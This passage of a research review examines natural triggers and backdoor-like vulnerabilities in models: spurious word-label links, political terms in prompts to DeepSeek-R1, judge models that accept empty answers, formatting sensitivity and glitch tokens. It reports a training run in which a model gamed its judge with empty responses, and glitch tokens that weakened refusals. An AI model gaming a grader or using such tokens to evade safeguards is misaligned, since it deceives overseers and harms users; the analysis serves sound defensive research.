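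| Reviews containing the word | Share that are negative | z |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 80% | 6 |
| 90,000 | 51% | 6 |

The word with 90,000 appearances barely predicts the label and would make a poor trigger, but it passes the test as easily as the word with 100. A high z means that a link almost certainly exists, but the link may still be weak. Pointwise mutual information, which Wallace and colleagues used to explain their SNLI triggers, measures only the strength of a link, regardless of how much evidence supports it, so it ranks the word with three appearances first.

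Much of the early evidence about such words came from SNLI. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues described its "annotation artefacts", words that crowd workers tended to use when writing a sentence to fit a particular label. Gardner and colleagues found many more, because their test also detects common words that appear only slightly more often with one label. The words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there".

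To test whether models learn these weaker links, Gardner and colleagues gave two fine-tuned models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 highest-z words with the 50 lowest. On SNLI, the model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller dataset of the same kind, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Shifts of this size would flip only the closest decisions. The researchers also acknowledge that one-word inputs are so unnatural that the same words may have a different effect in a sentence.

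Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label, and they argue that understanding language is such a task. The word "amazing" is common in favourable reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", and would not judge a review by that word alone. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "spurious", because "amazing" does help to sort real film reviews. Gardner and colleagues accept this, and object to the shortcut only when the goal is a model that understands how people express opinions. "Tomatoes" is a clearer case, since the word expresses no opinion.

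Collecting more data in the same way does not remove a spurious link between a word and a label. Gardner and colleagues imagine a collector who draws from balanced data with two labels, A and B, but rejects a fraction r of the examples that contain a certain word and have label B. For every example with the word and label A, 1 − r examples with the word and label B remain, so label A's share is 1/(2 − r), or 80% if r is 0.75. More data leaves that share unchanged but strengthens the evidence for the link. Four times as much data doubles the z-statistic, for example from 6 to 12.

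Editing the examples can remove the link, but only if the edits reverse the label about half the time. Suppose an editor rewrites each of the 100 reviews, 80 of which are negative, without changing the word. If every rewrite reverses the label, 80 of the new reviews are positive, so the link has only changed direction. The new reviews split evenly if half the rewrites in each group reverse it. Gardner and colleagues found this difference in two real datasets. Almost every significant link disappeared in a set of yes-or-no questions, where the edits reversed the answer 43% of the time for the median word. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the edited texts had about as many links as the originals.

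### Measuring the effect of an incidental attribute

The single-word test applies to datasets. To test a finished model, Reese and colleagues turn their definition of a natural vulnerability into a score. The score starts from how much the model's error rate changes with an incidental attribute, such as cloud cover in a satellite photograph.

Let M be 1 when the model makes an error and 0 when it does not. For inputs of a fixed class y, the effect of changing an attribute Z from z′ to z is

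E[M | do(Z = z), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = z′), Y = y]

E stands for the average, so each term is an error rate. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that somebody sets the attribute to that value instead of selecting pictures that already have it. Nobody can go back and photograph the same airfield an hour earlier, so Reese and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another, which lets them compare pictures that happen to have different values.

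They then convert the difference into a two-sample z-score:

z = (p − p′) / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

The two groups of pictures have error rates p and p′ and sizes n and n′, and p* is their combined error rate. Suppose a model misclassifies 60 of 200 cloudy pictures of hospitals and 30 of 200 clear ones. The error rates are 30% and 15%, p* is 22.5%, and z is about 3.6. The vulnerability score of the whole model is the largest z across all attributes, changes of value and classes.

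For their satellite trial, Reese and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on more than a million pictures in about 60 classes, and it classified 67% of test pictures correctly. For military facilities, the model made fewer errors on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 than on those from other hours (z = −14.3, where a negative value means fewer errors), so an adversary would gain from avoiding that hour.

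They chose that hour because it gave the most extreme result, which inflates the score. Their windows could start at any hour and last from one to twelve hours, giving 288 possibilities for each class. If the time of day had no effect and the windows were independent, the most extreme of 288 z-scores would still be around 3. Across every attribute and class, the search covered more than 100,000 combinations, and chance alone could push the most extreme z-score to about 4.5. This is far below 14.3, so selection cannot account for the result. Selection would matter for a model whose score was 4, or for comparing two models that the testers had searched with different numbers of windows. A tester could avoid the problem by choosing the window on half of the pictures and calculating the score on the other half.

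The assumption of independence is harder to fix. Many imaging satellites pass over each place at about the same local time, so if a dataset records universal time, the hour partly reveals the longitude. Pictures from 8:00 to 9:00 may then come mostly from certain countries, whose military bases may be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to the hour. Reese and colleagues also found a z of −15.5 for a band of map zones from roughly 30 to 60 degrees east, which could reflect the same geographical difference. They describe the analysis as exploratory. It shows when the model does better or worse, but not which attribute is responsible.

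### Political and geographical terms in prompts

A tester can measure how a phrase affects a model's answers by changing only that phrase in the prompt. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four language models to rate statements of economic and security policy, each randomly described as supported by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policy substantially lower when it was described as supported by China or Russia. DeepSeek's model was the main exception.

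This response can arise without anyone planting it, but it is a doubtful example of a natural trigger. When the models had to justify their ratings, they often treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a sign of risks such as surveillance. The four-property definition requires that a person's judgement stay the same, but a human analyst might also change a rating after learning who supports a policy.

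A coding task gives a cleaner test, because the customer's location should make no difference to whether a program is secure. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a test on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model. The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. The plain version told the model it was an assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 responses per model, and had another language model score the code for security.

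The share of R1's programs that were vulnerable rose from 19% with the plain prompt to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and of the Uyghurs. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied.

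The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses, from 50 tasks run five times each. A two-sample test comparing 27.2% (68 responses) with 19% gives a z of about 2.2. That would be suggestive for a single altered prompt, but CrowdStrike tested 120, and the largest of 120 chance differences would typically have a z of about 2.5. The case for an effect therefore depends on whether the code gets worse across all the prompts that mention Tibet, Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike says that several terms had significant effects, which supports this, but its post does not give the figures.

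CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek purposely trained the model to write insecure code, which would have made the terms planted triggers. It tentatively suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese regulations, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", could have given the model negative associations with certain names. These associations might then affect unrelated work. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others.

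Partial refusal is another possible explanation. In some cases, R1 called Falun Gong sensitive in its written reasoning, decided to focus on the technical question and produced a detailed plan, then refused to help in its final answer. If training pushes the model towards refusing such customers, the same pressure might make it write shorter or less careful programs when it does answer. This side effect would not require any general tendency to behave badly. The scoring could also have contributed to the measured difference. CrowdStrike's judge model agreed with a human on 91% of 85 programs, but an error rate of 9% is larger than the difference it had to measure. Random errors would only make that difference harder to detect, but errors that depended on names in the code could create a false one.

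In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports that he and a collaborator tried to repeat the result and failed. They compared two of the political terms with a control, running 20 tasks five times each. They scored the code from 1 to 5, then scored it again with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also used 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark that relies on static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules without running it. They found no noticeable difference in any of these tests. R1's general coding ability did not decline either, even when the prompt was much more hostile to the Chinese government.

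These tests were too small to rule out the original effect. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 responses per group would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time, and a test with 282 per group about two-thirds of the time. In the first test, 85% of the programs written without any political term already counted as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also warns that the CrowdStrike post leaves out many details of the design, and that neither he nor his collaborator has a background in security.

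A larger study suggests that irrelevant context does not generally make code less secure. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked seven models for the same kinds of program with and without the vocabulary of eight industries, including nuclear power, defence and healthcare. Across 5,355 tests, static analysis tools flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for full industry prompts, a difference that was not significant. When only the terminology changed, and not the task, the rate was 13.2%. No industry differed significantly from the neutral prompts.

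This makes it less likely that any mention of a customer would harm the code, but the study included no politically sensitive terms. R1 also produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and the tools flagged 1.8% of that code. The three teams' figures for R1 without political terms are therefore 1.8%, 19% and 85%. The teams used different tasks and different definitions of vulnerable code, and those choices changed the result far more than mentioning Tibet did. It is still unclear whether political terms make R1's code less secure. A new experiment could settle this with a fixed list of terms, several hundred tasks and a scoring method that does not depend on a language model's opinion.

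### Judge models that accept empty answers

The evidence is much stronger for stock phrases that judge models wrongly accept as correct answers. Developers use these language models to mark other models' answers, often as part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a reward. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and replies yes or no to whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems, and 94% of its responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted about 90% of these responses as correct.

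They then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two on a wider range of subjects. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was an error.

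| Judge | Accepted, on average | Highest for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The judges were otherwise competent. On ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human markers with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A person would never accept a colon as the solution to an algebra problem. For the weakest judges, these responses therefore come close to meeting all four properties of a backdoor vulnerability, although nobody trained the judges to accept them. Unlike "tomatoes", they replace the response being judged instead of being added to it.

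For some judges, the trigger may be the absence of an answer rather than a particular phrase. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and "Solution" 90.5%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own result, instead of the submitted answer, with the reference. When they tested this by removing the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of harder problems.

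This explanation is incomplete, because removing the question only lowered the rate from 62.3% to 50.1% on one of the broader benchmarks. GPT-4o's verdicts also depended heavily on the wording. It accepted a comma for 0.3% of the GSM8K problems but the "step by step" sentence for 53.6%, which looks more like a learned association between the openings of good solutions and a favourable verdict. Zhao and colleagues found further phrases by searching for sentences with similar embeddings. One of these, "Let's do this step by step.", succeeded on 50.0% of the same problems.

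Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters marked well and accepted few empty responses, but the acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses but barely agreed with human markers on ordinary ones. Asking a judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. This cut the 72-billion model's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one broad benchmark, but raised the 7-billion model's rate from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K.

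Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary marking examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. The smaller model accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did. The ten test phrases were not in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. This suggests, but does not prove, that the original judges failed because they had seen too few examples of responses that begin well and contain nothing.

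### Sensitivity to formatting

Punctuation can also change how well a model answers ordinary questions. Testers often put a few solved examples before a question to show the model the expected kind of answer. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 symbols such as commas, hashes and exclamation marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst symbol was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. A tester could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the symbol.

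On a test of common sense, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was less stable than the 8-billion-parameter version, with a gap of 40 points between its best and worst separators compared with 29.1. GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, with 78.59% correct when the separator was "@" and 32.97% when it was "?". Its average over all 30 symbols was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the total variance. GPT-4o was fairly stable across most symbols but performed very badly with this one. This pattern is closer to a natural trigger than a general sensitivity to format would be, although the question mark only lowers accuracy and does not produce a particular target answer.

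Su and colleagues examined attention in a simpler task, looking up an entry in a list of examples. With good separators, the model attended more to the relevant parts of the examples. Naming the separator in the prompt also helped, and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points. Both findings suggest that a bad separator makes it harder for the model to tell where one example ends and the next begins.

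Part of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve wordings of the instructions. Many benchmarks score answers by a rigid rule, such as taking the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, and this can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. Under such a rule, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored the full answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

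Given the weakness of judge models, that result needs a human check, which Hua and colleagues provided. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings, and their majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found a similar scoring problem in 140,000 responses from four models. Much of the difference in accuracy between prompt formats depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. However, neither study varied the separator between examples, so they do not show how much of the GPT-4o result is due to scoring.

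Averages can also stay stable while individual answers change. In the human marking, all twelve wordings led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of a set of graduate-level science questions. On the rest, changing the wording changed whether the answer was correct. If a wording helps on some questions and hurts on about as many others, the average hardly moves, and the wording is not a trigger because it has no consistent effect. To find wordings that do have a consistent effect, a tester has to record results for each change separately. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a system that does this by keeping every rewording that preserves a problem's meaning, reporting the best and worst accuracy alongside the usual figure, and linking each result to the change that produced it.

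## Anomalous tokens and why they disturb a model

"Tomatoes" became a trigger because a classifier gave the word too much weight. Anomalous tokens, also called glitch tokens, instead cause trouble because they appeared so rarely in training that the model learned almost nothing about them.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described the best-known examples in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, having found them by accident. They were grouping the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 shares with GPT-J, an open model, by how close their embeddings were. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.) A web search explained little, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute".

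Rumbelow and Watkins made the same request to an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. For "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn", it replied "You are a banana" about as often as "You are not a robot". They had set the temperature to 0, so the model should always have chosen its most likely next token and given the same reply. They guess that several continuations were almost equally likely and that tiny rounding errors decided between them.

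They then asked this model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and it failed on a few thousand. ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. About 241 of the 374 were fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed as "sovereignty". The other 133 or so made the models stall, invent words or give bizarre replies.

Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports a more controlled test on three open-weight models. Each prompt contained three examples of a string being repeated, followed by the string under test. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 anomalous tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

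| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

A model can copy a nonsense string it has never seen, because the tokenizer splits the string into several common tokens and the model copies them one at a time. It cannot do this with " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the tokenizer encodes as a single token.

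### How a token stays untrained

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes as tokens, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The developers then train the model on a different body of text, which they have usually filtered more carefully. If a string is common in the first text but absent from the second, it has a token that never appears in training.

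Several of the strange tokens are usernames from a Reddit forum whose members try to count to infinity. The token " davidjl" probably comes from davidjl123, the forum's most active member, who had made 163,477 posts when Willison (2023) described the case. Developers often leave this forum out of training data because of its low quality. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* (2023) summarises a later investigation by Rumbelow and Watkins, who traced most of the tokens they could explain to websites of this kind. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* supports this account. It counted how many files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token, and found that the rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens.

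A token can also go unused even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. Tokenizer training had to create " TheNitrome" before it could build " TheNitromeFan". If "Fan" nearly always follows " TheNitrome", the tokenizer nearly always uses the longer token, but the shorter one stays in the vocabulary.

Training cannot correct the embedding of a token that never appears. Let eₜ be the input embedding of token t, and let hᵢ be the vector that the model starts with at position i of a text. The gradient of the loss L for that embedding is

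∂L/∂eₜ = Σ ∂L/∂hᵢ, summed over the positions i where token t appears.

If t appears nowhere, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is zero. The embedding then keeps its initial random values unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every training step. Over n steps, weight decay multiplies this embedding by (1 − ηλ)ⁿ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0001, λ = 0.1 and 300,000 steps, the embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Weight decay also shrinks the embeddings of ordinary tokens, but gradient updates counteract the shrinkage.

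The measurements for GPT-J fit this description. Its embeddings are on average 1.003 from their common centre, while the one for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.063 away. GPT-2 XL shows the opposite pattern, with the embedding for "rawdownload" 3.34 from the centre, compared with an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values might explain the contrast. An unusual distance from the centre is therefore a clue that a token is anomalous, but such tokens can be unusually close or unusually far, depending on the model.

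A language model's layers learn to process the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Training doesn't shape how they respond to a vector unlike any of those, so the response depends on accidental details of the weights. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this disturbance in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 by comparing 6,425 tokens that the model failed to repeat with the same number that it repeated correctly. The two groups produced different patterns of attention and different activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. The differences were small in the early layers and larger from layer 19 onwards. Some difference near the output was inevitable, because they had chosen the tokens by whether the output was right. The growth from layer to layer is still what one would expect if a small error in the input grows as the model processes it.

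### Shared input and output embeddings

A model also has an output vector uᵥ for each token v. To choose the next token, it computes a final vector h and scores every token by the dot product h · uᵥ. At temperature 0, it picks the token with the highest score. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's input and output, which is called tying the embeddings, while GPT-J uses separate vectors.

Output vectors change even when their token never appears. At each position in the training text, the gradient for uᵥ is

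∂L/∂uᵥ = (pᵥ − yᵥ) h

Here pᵥ is the probability that the model gives to token v, and yᵥ is 1 if v is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For an unused token, yᵥ is always 0, so each step moves uᵥ away from h and lowers the token's score, until its probability is close to zero. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, an unused token therefore has an input vector that training never updated and an output vector that makes the token very unlikely to be chosen. The model may both misread the token and be unable to write it. Asking the model to repeat the token does not distinguish these two faults.

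With tied embeddings, a model uses the same vector to read a token and to score it as a possible output. A comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* points out that, for an anomalous token, training adjusts this vector a great deal through its use as an output but not through its use as an input. The vector ends up wherever it produces low scores, and the model then has to use it to read the token.

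Some vectors can never win, whatever h is. Suppose that u is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, u = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Then

h · u = Σ wᵢ(h · uᵢ) ≤ the largest h · uᵢ,

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Some other token always scores at least as high. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tested for this by generating random values of h and recording which token won. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never did, and these included 85 of the 133 strangest. When the experiment used random vectors in place of the real embeddings, every one of them won at least 16 times. This leaves 48 of the strange tokens unexplained, and it can't explain the most distant tokens in GPT-2 XL, because the point farthest from the centre is never an average of the others. GPT-2 XL was also the model that repeated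 anomalous tokens most successfully.

The same arithmetic may explain why a model sometimes replaces a token with one particular word. A model with tied embeddings would copy a token by producing an h that points roughly along the token's own vector. Suppose that vector is (0.1, 0.2) and a common word has the vector (1, 1). If h is (0.1, 0.2), the token scores 0.05 and the common word scores 0.3, so the model writes the common word every time. This may be how " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute", but that is a guess, since OpenAI has not released the weights of those models.

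### Finding the tokens

Asking a model to repeat every token finds anomalous tokens, but it takes at least one request per token, and recent vocabularies have up to 260,000. Researchers have developed several ways to decide which tokens to test first.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) first search the model's weights for token embeddings with unusual features, such as a very small length. They then ask the model to repeat the top candidates.

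Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. Their program, GlitchHunter, links tokens with similar embeddings in a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and concentrates on the suspicious ones. GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token. GlitchProber, by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the internal differences they found in Llama 2. It records attention and activations for a small labelled sample of tokens, then trains a simple classifier on them to screen the rest of the vocabulary.

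Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and about 10.8 when it spreads its prediction evenly over 50,000 tokens. Starting from one token, the program uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the most promising ones and continues from the one with the highest entropy. It uses the same linear estimate as the search for universal adversarial triggers, but only for nearby tokens, where it is more accurate.

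| Method | Tokens it tests first | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Those with unusual embeddings | Fewer glitch tokens than GlitchMiner, on average, in the same tests |
| GlitchHunter | Those in suspicious clusters | Precision up to 99.44%, average recall 63.20% |
| GlitchProber | Those with unusual activations | Average F1 score of 0.86 |
| GlitchMiner | Those that raise entropy | 612 glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tested |

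Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall is the share of glitch tokens that the program flags. The F1 score combines the two. GlitchHunter's figures correspond to an F1 of 0.77 at most, so GlitchProber looks better, but the two teams tested different sets of models. Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and Land and Bartolo's method on the same ten models, and GlitchMiner found about 10% more glitch tokens than the best earlier result. It found 612 in the first 1,000 tokens and about 368 in the next 1,000.

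Searching for high entropy has a weakness as a way to find triggers. If a model always reads a token as "distribute", it is confidently wrong, so its entropy is low. GlitchMiner looks first for tokens that make the model's output uncertain, so it may find a token with a fixed wrong reading late or not at all.

The teams also disagree about how common glitch tokens are, mainly because they define them differently. Li and colleagues tested seven models, which used three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. By this definition, 7,895 tokens (4.3%) were glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues used only repetition, which should have given a lower rate, yet they counted 20% of Llama 2's vocabulary. Wu and colleagues required a token to fail with three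 different prompts, which should exclude many tokens that fail only because of a prompt's wording. Only the stricter tests come close to isolating tokens that the model barely saw in training.

### Repairing tokens in a frozen model

If an untrained embedding is the problem, a model should do better when the same text is split into smaller, familiar tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models in *GlitchPatch*, without changing any weights. In one example, the model received "fortawesome" as a single token and described a game about building forts. When they added a space to make "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons.

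The obvious repair, deleting the tokenizer rule that creates a glitch token, increased the total number of glitch tokens on Qwen3.8-27B. It fixed 40.7% of them but broke 6.5% of normal tokens, which are far more numerous. The tokenizer builds long tokens out of shorter ones, so deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevented it from producing "Infrastructure", which had worked well.

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces glitch tokens after tokenization. For each glitch token, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text, tests the most promising ones on the model and stores the best in a table. When the glitch token appears in a prompt, it substitutes the stored sequence. "Infrastructure" is a different token, so it stays intact.

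Tang and colleagues used the same three tasks as Li and colleagues. Their results for five of the models show how much the count depends on the definition.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails any task | Share of the latter repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% of vocabulary | 11.9% of vocabulary | 87.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 13.2% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 17.2% | 85.0% |
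| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 12.4% | 91.0% |

The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one failed on about 6,100 more tokens, so the tokenizer cannot explain the difference. The tasks probably measure general ability in part, since a weaker model is more likely to miscount the letters even in a token it has seen often. Tang and colleagues argue that counting is not a general weakness, because the models counted correctly for more than 80% of their vocabularies. That is a fair point about most tokens, but it doesn't show that the models rarely saw the ones they failed on.

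Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average. The best of three earlier methods, all of which intervene inside the model, repaired 70.7%. GlitchProber, which can also repair tokens by adjusting activations, repaired 24.6% in this comparison, about half the rate Zhang and colleagues had reported for their own set of models. Some tokens have no alternative spelling because they are single bytes or very short units, and these made up 5% of the glitch tokens on Qwen3.8-27B.

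The 85% figure is probably higher than the benefit a user would notice, because GlitchPatch chooses replacements by how well they help the model repeat, spell and count, and the final evaluation tests the same three skills with different prompts. Tang and colleagues also tested models on answering questions about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing identifiers in code. On these tasks, with text that contained glitch tokens, average accuracy over five models rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. This supports the explanation based on embeddings, because the text and the model stayed the same and only the tokens changed. The remaining errors may come from ordinary difficulty with strange names.

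These tests show that models from 2026 still have glitch tokens in the broad sense. Willison (2025) linked to an exploration in which DeepSeek's V3 and R1 mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression. The evidence for closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues list GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but they cite online posts rather than tests of their own. The post about GPT-6 is a bug report of an endless loop of repeated tokens, which could have other causes.

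### Whether a glitch token is a trigger

Most glitch tokens have no fixed target, so they fall outside the four-property definition of a backdoor vulnerability. Even the recurring answers may not be specific to particular tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of GPT-3's replies contained the fragment " newcom", whichever of the 133 tokens they used. The fragment seems to be a default output when the model cannot interpret its input.

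A few tokens produce more consistent responses. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat " Dragonbound", it answered "Deity" to all twelve versions of the request. ChatGPT reliably repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". It repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" at first but as "406" a couple of weeks later, so updates to the model may have changed some of these responses.

The substitutions also differ between related models. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while text-davinci-002 turned it into "disperse". EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that instruction-following models reacted to such tokens much as their base models did. The reactions were consistent enough to identify which base model a developer had used,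 so at least some are stable properties of the weights.

A token is not a trigger just because a model misreads it the same way each time. The twelve requests that produced "Deity" all asked for the same thing in slightly different words. Showing that " Dragonbound" is a trigger would require adding it to many unrelated inputs and finding that it moved the answers towards one target. It may only act like a word with the wrong meaning, which affects a sentence about that word and little else.

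Glitch tokens may do little to disrupt the text around them. Tang and colleagues placed glitch tokens in a passage, asked questions about the normal tokens next to them, and found that repairing the glitch tokens changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The repair should have made a larger difference if the glitch tokens had been disrupting the surrounding text.

In another of their experiments, however, glitch tokens shifted the models' behaviour in a consistent direction. They inserted the tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. After GlitchPatch replaced the tokens, the rate fell to 6.1%. The wording was otherwise identical, so the tokens themselves weakened the refusals, which is close to what an attacker would want from a trigger. But the 23.4% is an average over many glitch tokens, so it does not show that any one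 of them works on most requests. Testing a single token on all 1,000 requests would show whether it does.

None of these studies shows a glitch token setting off a backdoor detector. A detector that tries every token in the vocabulary could in principle flag a glitch token with a consistent output, but it would probably miss erratic ones because it looks for a single target. A detector based on gradient search seems less likely to find glitch tokens in a model like GPT-J, where their embeddings are close to the centre. The search scores candidates by their embeddings and tests only the few that score best. A token near the centre scores close to the average, so it will seldom be tested.

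## Whether natural triggers are as strong as planted ones

An attacker who plants a trigger can keep training the model until the trigger works almost every time, whereas a natural trigger is only as strong as ordinary training happened to make it. A fair comparison must account for a trigger's size as well as its success rate, because a patch that covers most of a photograph will change almost any model's answer. Two studies made this comparison in image models. Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every model they examined and consider them as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues also found natural triggers but judged them less severe.

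### Natural counterparts of known attacks

Tao and colleagues collected 20 published ways of planting a trigger and looked for natural versions of them. Their 56 downloaded models were 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse computer code. For triggers that change part of a picture, they searched among functions of this form:

g(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

Here x is the picture, δ is a pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. A second template handles changes to the whole picture, such as a colour filter. It converts the picture into internal features, alters them with a small trainable layer, and converts the result back into a picture.

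The search looks for the g that minimises the average of

L(f(g(x)), yₜ) + λk(d/β)ᵇ

The first term is small when the model gives the target label. In the second term, d is the size of the change, β is the largest size allowed, and λ, k and b are constants, with b greater than 1. If b were 4, the second term would be 16 times as large for a change of twice the allowed size as for one exactly at the limit. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated.

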